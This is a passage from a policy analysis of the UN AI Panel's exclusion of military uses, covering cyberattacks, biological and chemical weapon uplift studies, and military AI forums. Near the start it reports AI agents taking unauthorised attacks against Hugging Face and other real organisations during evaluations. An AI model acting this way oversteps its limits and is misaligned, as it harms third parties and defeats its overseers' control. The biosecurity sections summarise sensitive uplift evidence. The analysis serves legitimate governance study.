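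The Hugging Face attack falls within scope under all four approaches, but only because investigators eventually learned who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Between those dates, an assessor could not have said whether the attack was military, criminal or accidental. A scope clause based on the user or purpose is hard to apply when an attack's source is unknown, and many cyberattacks remain unattributed for much longer than four days.

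Capability tests can show that agents are able to break into a company, but not whether they will do so without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did in this case. Assessors therefore also need to test what models do when left alone. The AI Security Institute did this with Astra in September and found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

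In an accident during one of the institute's own routine cyber evaluations, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute is a civilian government body, so all four approaches would classify the incident as civilian. If a defence ministry's laboratory had run the same test and caused the same harm, a clause based on the user would have excluded the incident.

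### Proposals for handling states

The tidiest option is to leave state conduct to the UN's cybersecurity process and let the Panel study everything else. Diplomats have discussed state behaviour in cyberspace at the UN since the late 1990s, under the Assembly's disarmament committee. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure and should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. In July 2025 a working group open to all member states ended its mandate by agreeing to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

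An advantage of this option is that governments have already accepted the forum and its subject. The Panel also would not have to decide whether a particular state was behind an attack. But the Mechanism negotiates by consensus and has no scientific body of its own to measure what models can do. Its norms concern the behaviour of states, so they offer little guidance on an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Diplomats who discuss how to report vulnerabilities also need to know how quickly AI is finding them, which someone outside the Mechanism has to assess. Leaving state conduct to the Mechanism therefore makes sense only if the Panel continues to assess capabilities in a form that diplomats can use.

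The Panel could instead follow the Safety Report and treat published reports of state-linked attacks like any other evidence. This would give a fuller picture, but the evidence is lopsided. American developers can see which groups misuse their models, and have little reason to publish operations by their own government. A catalogue of state attackers based on their reports would therefore consist mainly of rivals of the United States. Such a catalogue would be much harder to adopt for the Panel than for the Safety Report, because the Panel has members from China, Iran and Russia as well as the United States and needs broad agreement on its text.

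The Panel could instead extend its wording on chemical and biological misuse to cyber, and exclude cyber misuse as far as it concerns the military domain. That would be consistent, but hard to apply to attacks of unknown origin. It could also force the Panel to ignore GTG-1002 if the group turned out to be military, even though a criminal gang with the same model could do similar damage to the same companies.

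A better solution would be to describe attackers by their resources. An assessor could report what a beginner, a criminal gang with a few specialists and a large, well-funded team could each achieve with the same model, without naming any group or government. Researchers can already measure part of this. In tests on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the units in which models process text). An attacker who could pay for more computing would therefore probably get further.

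This approach can also account for some state behaviour. In the last row of the patching example, 12.5% of machines were exposed on the day the exploit was ready. The average exposure across all flaws would rise to about 17% if governments kept 5% of flaws secret, and to 30% if they kept 20% secret. An assessor could publish the whole range and leave each government to consider where its conduct falls.

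Scientific assessment is much less useful for judging how often states will attack or how they will respond to attacks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion expected AI to create new problems of control, escalation and attribution in cyber operations. A government that mistook a runaway test for a foreign attack might retaliate against the wrong country, and measuring the model would not show how likely that is. The UN's cybersecurity process is better suited to this question, because the answer depends on what governments tell each other in the first few days after an incident.

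The Panel could make this choice soon. It published its box ten days before the attack on Hugging Face and two months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so the box already needs updating. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. A thematic brief could come sooner. Cyber is not among the topics the Panel has listed for briefs, but the list is open.

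## Biological and chemical capabilities

The UN Panel treats only part of the misuse of biology and chemistry as within its mandate. AI's effect on such misuse is harder to test than its effect on cyberattacks, because a model can break into a simulated network by itself, while anyone who wants a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. How much a model helps therefore depends heavily on who is using it.

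### How the Panel divided the subject

In section 4.1 of its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors, such as criminals and terrorists, among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The Panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand how large the risk is and when it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic.

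In section 4.2, the Panel excludes malicious use of these technologies from its mandate where it concerns the military domain. The two sections draw the line differently, one by user and the other by field of activity, so some cases fall between them.

| | Outside the military domain | Within the military domain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-State actor | Within the mandate and named as an evidence gap, such as a criminal who poisons food | Unclear, such as a rebel group that uses a toxic gas in a civil war |
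| State | Apparently within the mandate but not named as a gap, such as a civilian secret service that poisons an exile | Outside the mandate, such as an army's weapons programme |

The rest of the Panel's report mostly discusses cases near the top left of this table. The executive summary warns about "novice private actors", and the box on cyber capabilities mentions help for private actors in spreading biological threats. But some non-State actors are not novices. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had trained scientists and a great deal of money when it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its attempts at biological attacks failed. A similar group today would fit section 4.1 but not the executive summary's description.

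### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both define the weapons they ban by their intended purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI.

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention similarly treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with it. The treaty also lists chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but the ban covers unlisted chemicals too.

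Under the criterion, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the gas becomes a chemical weapon when someone fills shells with it, as armies did in the First World War. Because the ban isn't limited to a list of substances, it also covers those unknown when the treaties were written, including any that scientists design with AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some military purposes, provided they do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may store poisonous rocket fuel, for example, but a private company may not make a nerve agent for use as a weapon. The treaties bind states, which must stop people and companies on their territory from doing what the treaties forbid.

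The next table compares the treaties with scope clauses that exclude military work by user or by purpose.

| Case | Excluding by user | Excluding by purpose | Under the treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal makes a poison to extort money from a company | In | In | Banned |
| An army makes a biological weapon | Out | Out | Banned |
| A private contractor makes a biological weapon for an army | In | Out | Banned |
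| An army hospital develops a vaccine that civilians also need | Out | In | Allowed |

Whether a report on non-military AI covers a contractor's weapon or an army's vaccine depends on how its scope clause is worded. If the clause excludes AI based on who uses it, an assessor could study the contractor's weapon but not the army's vaccine, which is the opposite of what most people would want from such a report.

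The term "military domain" also fits this subject awkwardly, because almost every government has agreed by treaty that these weapons have no lawful military use. A secret weapons programme is therefore arguably more an international crime than a military application of AI. The Panel could have used that argument to treat the subject as within its mandate, but this would have been a bold reading of resolution 79/325. An illegal weapon held by an army is still military in the ordinary sense of the word, and few governments would have expected a new scientific body to investigate treaty violations.

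### Three hard cases

State programmes are usually the easiest case to classify, but states also use these substances away from the battlefield. Britain accused Russian military intelligence officers of using a nerve agent against a former spy, Sergei Skripal, in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denied. If Britain is right, the attackers were military, but their purpose was assassination, and the woman who later died was a local civilian. It is unclear from the Panel's wording whether AI that helped with such an attack would concern the military domain.

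It is also unclear whether the Panel can study state-sponsored groups, because it does not define "non-State actor" in either section. The UN Security Council defined the term in resolution 1540 of 2004 as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". No party to the conventions can lawfully authorise a biological attack. Under a literal reading of that definition, a group that a government secretly pays to prepare one could therefore still count as non-State, and the Panel could study it, though the government would very likely dispute this.

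Defensive research is the hardest to classify, since scientists may have to study a weapon to protect people from it. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs, to learn how such bombs behaved. American officials called the project defensive, but critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention bans making such devices at all. The CIA is a civilian agency and a private contractor did the work, so an assessment that excluded only military users would probably still have covered the project.

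Anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them on his own initiative. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. On the FBI's account, he was a non-State actor because he acted without orders, but he had military training, equipment and materials.

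AI developers also have to make these distinctions, and they consider both who the user is and what the work is for. When Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it blocked frontier biology research in Fable 5, the version for the general public. It was setting up a separate programme to give vetted users access to those abilities for beneficial work. A defence laboratory could have a beneficial purpose and still concern a reviewer because of whom it works for.

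### What models do for novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what existing tools allow. For a novice, those tools are mainly search engines, textbooks and videos.

Language models help novices a lot on written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet across eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity. Models can also outscore specialists on written tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

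The 2026 Safety Report covers biological and chemical weapons in section 2.1.4. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It also stresses that the practical risk remains uncertain, because an attacker would still need materials and skills. The first large laboratory trial appeared just after the report was published, so the report could not draw on it.

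For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to language models and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitated the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

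Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person does not suggest that the models made anyone worse at the tasks. The results do rule out the very large improvement the team had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The team calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both no effect (a value of 1) and a modest disadvantage. The team put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

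Other results suggest a small benefit. People with models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. But people who used the models more did no better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models helped, while the group without them became more convinced that they would have.

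The trial is the best available evidence on novices, but it is a poor guide to the greatest risk from frontier models, as Hong and colleagues warn. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. On the other hand, participants received a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real novice would have to find without attracting attention. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, sat on its advisory board and gave input on the design, but had no authority over the design.

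Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory test with a 2026 model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in November that tested only planning. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Graders checked each plan against 14 requirements. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial had a small sample with one large outlier, so it cannot establish this. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials, which should be more informative.

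### What models do for trained and well-resourced users

Most of the evidence on skilled users comes from developers. Anthropic publishes it in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and report their test results. The company uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1** covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
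- **CB-2** covers new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

The two thresholds cover different users and different weapons. Neither depends on whether the user works for a government, so an army laboratory and a well-funded terrorist group would both count as well-resourced teams.

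Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, although it says it cannot be sure. This helps to explain why the decision is compatible with Hong's results, in which participants struggled in the laboratory. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology knowledge where experts averaged 0.22. But models were already outscoring experts on such tests at the time of Hong's study, so the score is weak evidence of what a beginner could make.

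Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold but was close to it. It wrote that the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It placed the model below the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced original ideas and often went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them.

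In a harmless exercise, six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease, worked on designing a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. Each biologist was paired with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease expert beat all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

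With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if they and the specialists were equally good with the model, so the result is no evidence that generalists were better. But Anthropic was worried that the model had removed the specialists' advantage, and the lack of a clear win by the specialists is enough to support that worry. The estimate of time saved is weaker because it relies on the graders' judgement rather than a comparison with a group that worked without AI.

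Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, partly because they spotted technical problems that the model had not flagged. Graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time, and one chemist gave it 0.

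Both exercises took place on paper. In another test, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work, and it noted that getting the best results from the model took considerable skill in both science and AI.

Companies can also change the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that an earlier version of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist, as the new wording describes, is harder than helping a team. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as a model that would raise an expert team's chances seems closer to the old wording. An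 international assessor should therefore report what a model did in each test as well as whether it met the company's threshold.

This evidence suggests that trained people gain more from current models in practice than novices do. The comparison is indirect, because Hong's team measured physical work with older models and Anthropic measured plans with newer ones. A plausible explanation, given in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, is that people with some university training ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it considered the uplift limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, but it was less certain about people who already have expertise.

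### Whether the split hides the most capable users

Critics of the Panel's split can cite this evidence. If uplift grows with skill and money, the research gap the Panel named concerns the group that gains least, while its scope excludes the armies best able to exploit a model. Anthropic has discussed states more openly than the Panel can. It wrote that a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. It did not think that states were making this a priority.

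The usual reply is that states already have the expertise and that treaties bind them. A government with a mature weapons programme employs the specialists a model might replace, so it has less to gain from the model. It also has much more to lose than a terrorist group if its enemies discover that it has broken a treaty.

An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for each side to be right. Suppose AI makes everyone who tries to make a weapon 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

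| | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes | Chance that a success leads to an attack | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.014% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Skilled private groups | 20 | 1% | 1.4% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |
| State programmes | 3 | 50% | 70% | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |

States account for most of the extra weapons but the fewest extra attacks, because they rarely use the weapons they make. The Panel's focus looks reasonable on these figures, but it would look much less so if a state's attack killed more than about 13 times as many people as a private group's, since state attacks would then cause more expected deaths. Existing expertise also limits the possible improvement. A programme that already succeeds 90% of the time cannot become 1.4 times as likely to succeed, because its chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

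Treaties provide only limited reassurance about biological and chemical weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a very large weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. That convention still has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, but international investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

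Some states also lack the expertise. The Anthropic exercises suggest that a model is most useful to a team of competent generalists without a top specialist. Few great powers fit that description, but a smaller state with good universities and no history of weapons work could, as could a wealthy private group. The reply is therefore weaker for new programmes, where a model could supply the expertise they lack, than for established ones.

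The split hides less than the critics fear if the Panel examines everything it is allowed to. A wealthy terrorist group is a non-State actor, so the Panel can already study what well-resourced teams achieve with advanced models, and much of what it learns would also apply to a small state's laboratory. It cannot examine whether any government is attempting such work. So far, however, the Panel has written mainly about novices. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, also chose novices for its November trial.

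## Whether other forums supply the missing assessment

A government can accept that the UN Panel must exclude military AI and still ask who studies it. The interim Safety Report assumed that other forums did, at least for autonomous weapons. Officials discuss military AI in several forums, but in most of them they exchange views or negotiate wording that governments can accept, rather than weigh evidence.

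Suppose a relief agency and an army use the same general-purpose model to plan deliveries, and an assessor wants to know how it behaves when the deadline shrinks from a day to ten minutes and half the incoming reports contradict each other. The assessor would need tests of the public model, some knowledge of the army's version, and accounts of how planners in both organisations used the model's output.

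### The General Assembly's military track

Eight months before it limited the Panel to the non-military domain, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), deals with the whole life cycle of AI applied in the military domain, from pre-design to decommissioning, and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

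That works well for a missile but less well for a shared planning model, because a civilian company does most of the model's design and testing before any army buys it. Neither resolution settles whether the army's purchase brings those early stages under resolution 79/239 or whether they remain civilian and belong to the Panel, so a diplomat could argue either.

Resolution 79/239 recognises a need to "further assess" the effects of military AI but does not set up a body to do so. It encourages states to continue their own assessments and asks the Secretary-General to summarise their views. The resulting summary, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), draws on 49 submissions from states, the Red Cross and other organisations, civil society groups, scientists and companies.

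According to Bruun and colleagues, states listed greater speed and a lower probability of error among the benefits of military AI, and shorter decision times and miscalculation among the dangers. The same planning model could have all of these effects under different conditions. An assessor would try to find out which conditions matter, but the Secretary-General's task was only to report what states had told him.

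In his own conclusions, he urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and he recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Assembly partly followed that recommendation by arranging the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Under its decision, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to give the Assembly's disarmament committee a "written factual summary" of the talks.

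UNODA's programme, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included topics close to the test question. One session covered how armies test AI systems and what those tests miss. Others covered software that supports urgent decisions and how civilian models might affect cybersecurity. Delegates were also due to discuss the meaning of "military domain" on the first day, a year and a half after the General Assembly used the phrase in resolution 79/239.

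But each session lasted two hours at most, and UNODA asked delegations to keep their general remarks to three minutes. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the main point of agreement was that further consultations would be useful. Even if a factual summary of such a meeting records that many delegations worried about rushed decisions, it can't supply evidence on how often a rushed planning model makes a mistake.

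Bruun and colleagues judged that, except on autonomous weapons, many of the conversations about AI and peace were still "exploratory" in 2025, with states agreeing on terms and listing concerns. Their judgement still looked fair in October 2026, when UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a glossary of words such as "autonomy" and "safety" because governments and companies were using them differently.

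### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has led the work. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. In 2025 it met for ten days, mostly to go through successive versions of a draft that its Dutch chair updates.

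The group has produced more than any other forum discussed here. It agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them. Support grew for a scheme that would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict the rest. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the group had reached consensus on elements of an instrument by November 2026 but had not decided whether it should be binding.

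The convention's review conference that month was supposed to build on this. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They settled on the two-year extension, during which the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

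The group's disputes show why its work is no substitute for an assessment. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, but most other states wanted to drop it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. No experiment could settle that argument, and Bruun and colleagues trace such disputes to states' interests in which of their weapons a future instrument would cover.

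The group's subject is also narrow. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to take control for the last 500 metres of an attack, which is close to what the group has in mind. A model that plans a convoy's route falls outside that subject. A model that ranks targets probably does too if an officer approves each strike, which is how the American military is reported to have used Claude. The interim Safety Report was right that states discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere, but those discussions have not produced a regular scientific review of the weapons and barely touch general-purpose models.

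### The military AI summits

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have a broader subject. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea, which lead the process, also sponsored the Assembly's two resolutions on military AI. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes the summits as a pragmatic alternative to treaty talks, built on voluntary coordination and practical tools.

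The 2026 summit's text, "Pathways to Action", covers legal compliance, sustained human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. Only 35 of the roughly 80 states present signed it, according to Ermert (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China did not sign, and Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe both as increasingly detached from the process, at least for now. The text also recommends that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail, which suggests that the signatories did not think anyone was doing this well enough.

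The summits did commission something closer to an assessment. In 2023 they asked an independent expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, to write a guidance report, which it launched at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who worked on the report and heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, praised it for clarifying the field's concepts and scope, and said it suggested plenty of steps for states to take domestically.

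The summit had asked for those suggestions, so the report is advice to governments and not a scientific assessment. This matters more because the Commission's task was a single report, whereas the UN Panel has to update its evidence every year. The models that armies use have changed since the Commission's report was published.

### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR director Robin Geiss cited the proposed alert system as a sign that countries in different political blocs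 share worries about AI.

The channel could be very useful if a runaway test looked like a foreign attack, because officials could explain within hours that nobody had ordered it. But it would be a poor source of evidence for anyone else, because other governments would probably not hear what the two said, and both have reason to keep quiet about faults in their own army's models. The two governments probably hold more evidence on the test question than any international body, because each can test its own military versions. They might find it easier to share their methods, such as how to simulate a deadline, than their results, but so far they have announced no commitment to share either.

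### Whether the talks lack technical expertise

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that defence officials led the first attempts at regulation with little scientific input, and that technical experts remain underrepresented at the UN and at the REAIM summits. They partly blame this for poor definitions. One influential proposal would cover only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which would exempt most weapons in use or close to deployment.

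Their alternative starts from how a system behaves. A military system would need extra oversight if it met two conditions:

- It depends on machine learning, in a way that brings risks particular to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
- An ability that requires AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without a human in charge.

Because advice counts, a general-purpose model that suggests targets would qualify even if an officer approved every strike. The same model would not qualify while it was used only to schedule food lorries, although a bad schedule can also do harm.

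Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want a voluntary group of states to maintain shared testing standards. These would include benchmarks, limits on how far performance may fall in new conditions, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. A targeting model trained on pictures of forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert, and a standard test could reveal this before the model was used in a war. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff and keep sensitive details secret. The proposal would provide a good method for answering the test question, but outsiders would see the scores only if governments published them.

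There seems to be no published reply to the paper, but the June 2026 exchanges weaken its claim a little. The programme listed 18 expert speakers for the working sessions. At least four had technical jobs, including the head of engineering at an Indian drone maker and an engineering academic from Australia. But the companies whose general-purpose models armies have been buying were thinly represented. Microsoft's speaker was its director of digital diplomacy, and none of the 18 was listed as working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

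A more serious objection is that a lack of expertise may not be what is holding the talks back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the lack of AI experts the most critical reason for slow progress, while Bruun and colleagues emphasise the interests of states. The November conference fits the second explanation better, because it could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty even though the expert group had already agreed on elements of an instrument. Better science would probably not have changed the votes of governments that want to avoid restrictions, but it is still needed to answer the test question, whatever treaty states eventually write.

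### Who could answer the test question

UNIDIR is the most promising candidate because it is a research institute. It opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026 and planned to launch a forum there on 22 October for governments, companies and researchers. The forum was to write voluntary guidelines for companies, compile a glossary and study misuse of AI by armed groups, according to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026). None of these tasks would review the evidence on military AI as a whole.

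The centre's wider agenda is closer to what the test question requires. It includes military command systems, crisis management, how people work with machines, and the testing and transparency of AI systems, according to Arab48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026). The forum cannot issue binding decisions, but an assessor does not need that power.

Geiss said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, including the United States and Russia, which had voted against the informal exchanges. One explanation is that governments find research less threatening than talks that might lead to rules. But they could still object if the research embarrassed them, and an institute that depends on their money might hesitate to publish it.

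The table shows how far each body could get with the model that the relief agency and the army share.

| Body | The public model | The army's version and how staff use it | A published review of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Yes | No | Yes, every year |
| Informal exchanges on military AI | Only as it bears on military use | Yes, if states volunteer information | No, only a summary of the talks |
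| Expert group on autonomous weapons | No | Only if the system selects and attacks targets | No |
| REAIM summits | Only as it bears on military use | Yes, if participants volunteer information | One guidance report, in 2025 |
| US–China channel | Possibly, after an incident | Possibly, in confidence | None announced |
| UNIDIR's centre | Probably | Yes, if armies and companies cooperate | Possible, but not a stated duty |

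Only UNIDIR's centre could plausibly study both halves of the question and publish its findings. It would need a regular duty to review the evidence, an agreed way to choose the reviewers, and a set occasion for reporting to governments, all of which the Panel has and the centre apparently lacks. It would also need armies to describe their failures, which no mandate can guarantee.

Dividing the question between two bodies can make a rare fault harder to recognise, even if both do their work well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tight deadline makes the model skip an essential check in one plan out of 500. The Panel reviews 300 civilian plans and a military body reviews 300 military ones. An assessor who sees the fault once may dismiss it as a fluke, but two cases suggest a pattern. Each body has about a 12% chance of seeing the fault at least twice, and the chance that at least one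 of them does is 23%. If a single assessor could read all 600 plans, the chance would be 34%.

Pooling would help even more with faults that pass between organisations. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026), which grew out of remarks at the June exchanges, Irma Argüello warns that risks can arise from interactions among systems, suppliers, human operators and crises.

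Governments could fix this by merging some of the forums. NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"* reports that India said at the June exchanges that parallel processes carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and that states disagreed about which forum should set the rules. Just Security sees the exchanges as a possible route to a single, universal forum, though the great powers' reluctance to make rules together will make that difficult. A merged forum would save diplomats time, but it would help answer the test question only if governments also gave it scientists and let them examine the civilian model.

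## Methods for handling what an assessment leaves out

Unless governments merge the forums, anyone who assesses civilian AI will have to decide what to tell readers about military AI. Assessors have used eight methods, ranging from one sentence in the introduction to a separate study. The methods differ in how much work they take and how much readers can learn about what the assessment leaves out.

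### Short statements and narrower questions

The easiest method is to state the exclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does this in its scope statement, which acknowledges that military uses carry risks but excludes them. Readers learn that the gap exists but not how large it is.

Readers can also miss a report's statement that it excludes military uses. The executive summary of the WIC report ranks crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing real-world concerns, but doesn't repeat that the ranking covers only civilian settings. The report is more careful when it rates how ready 24 countries are to govern AI, warning readers not to draw conclusions about countries outside the sample. It could have given a similar warning about military uses in one more sentence.

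The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states its exclusion of military uses on page 45 of its report. The executive summary, on page 8, says the report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. A minister who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that military uses were less pressing, although the Panel never made that comparison.

An assessor can also refer readers to another forum, as the interim Safety Report did for lethal autonomous weapons. This works only if the forum publishes evidence, and few forums on military AI do. A general reference to "other fora" also doesn't tell readers which document to consult. In a useful referral, the assessor would name a document, its date and the question it addresses, or say that no such document exists.

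The third method limits the analysis to certain actors. The UN Panel did this when it named chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors as a gap in the evidence. This approach keeps whatever researchers know about novices and criminals but leaves out the best-equipped users. It also requires knowing who the user was, which is often unclear after a cyberattack.

The fourth method, reporting capabilities without naming users, avoids that difficulty. The Panel's box on cyber capabilities gives scores and discoveries without identifying an attacker. This method includes what evaluators can measure but omits how people will use the capabilities.

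Such results are incomplete by the Panel's own standard. Its governance chapter states that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its "tools, environment and users", and not only the model. An assessor can fill part of this gap by reporting the tools, computing budget and human help the model had, none of which reveals a nationality.

### Testing in secret and publishing a summary

Some tests require knowledge that only governments have. A tester has to know how nuclear warheads work to judge whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous, but may not be allowed to explain the verdict to the company that built the chatbot. Officials can run such tests in secret and publish a summary.

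Anthropic has worked this way since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that it did not run its own tests for nuclear risks because NNSA tested its models, and that it did not publish the results. NNSA gave even Anthropic only high-level scores and advice.

In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic described a filter they had built to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Because NNSA could not share secret material and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, they tested the filter on invented prompts. Anthropic reported that it sorted 96% of them correctly, catching nearly 95% of the worrying ones and raising no false alarms.

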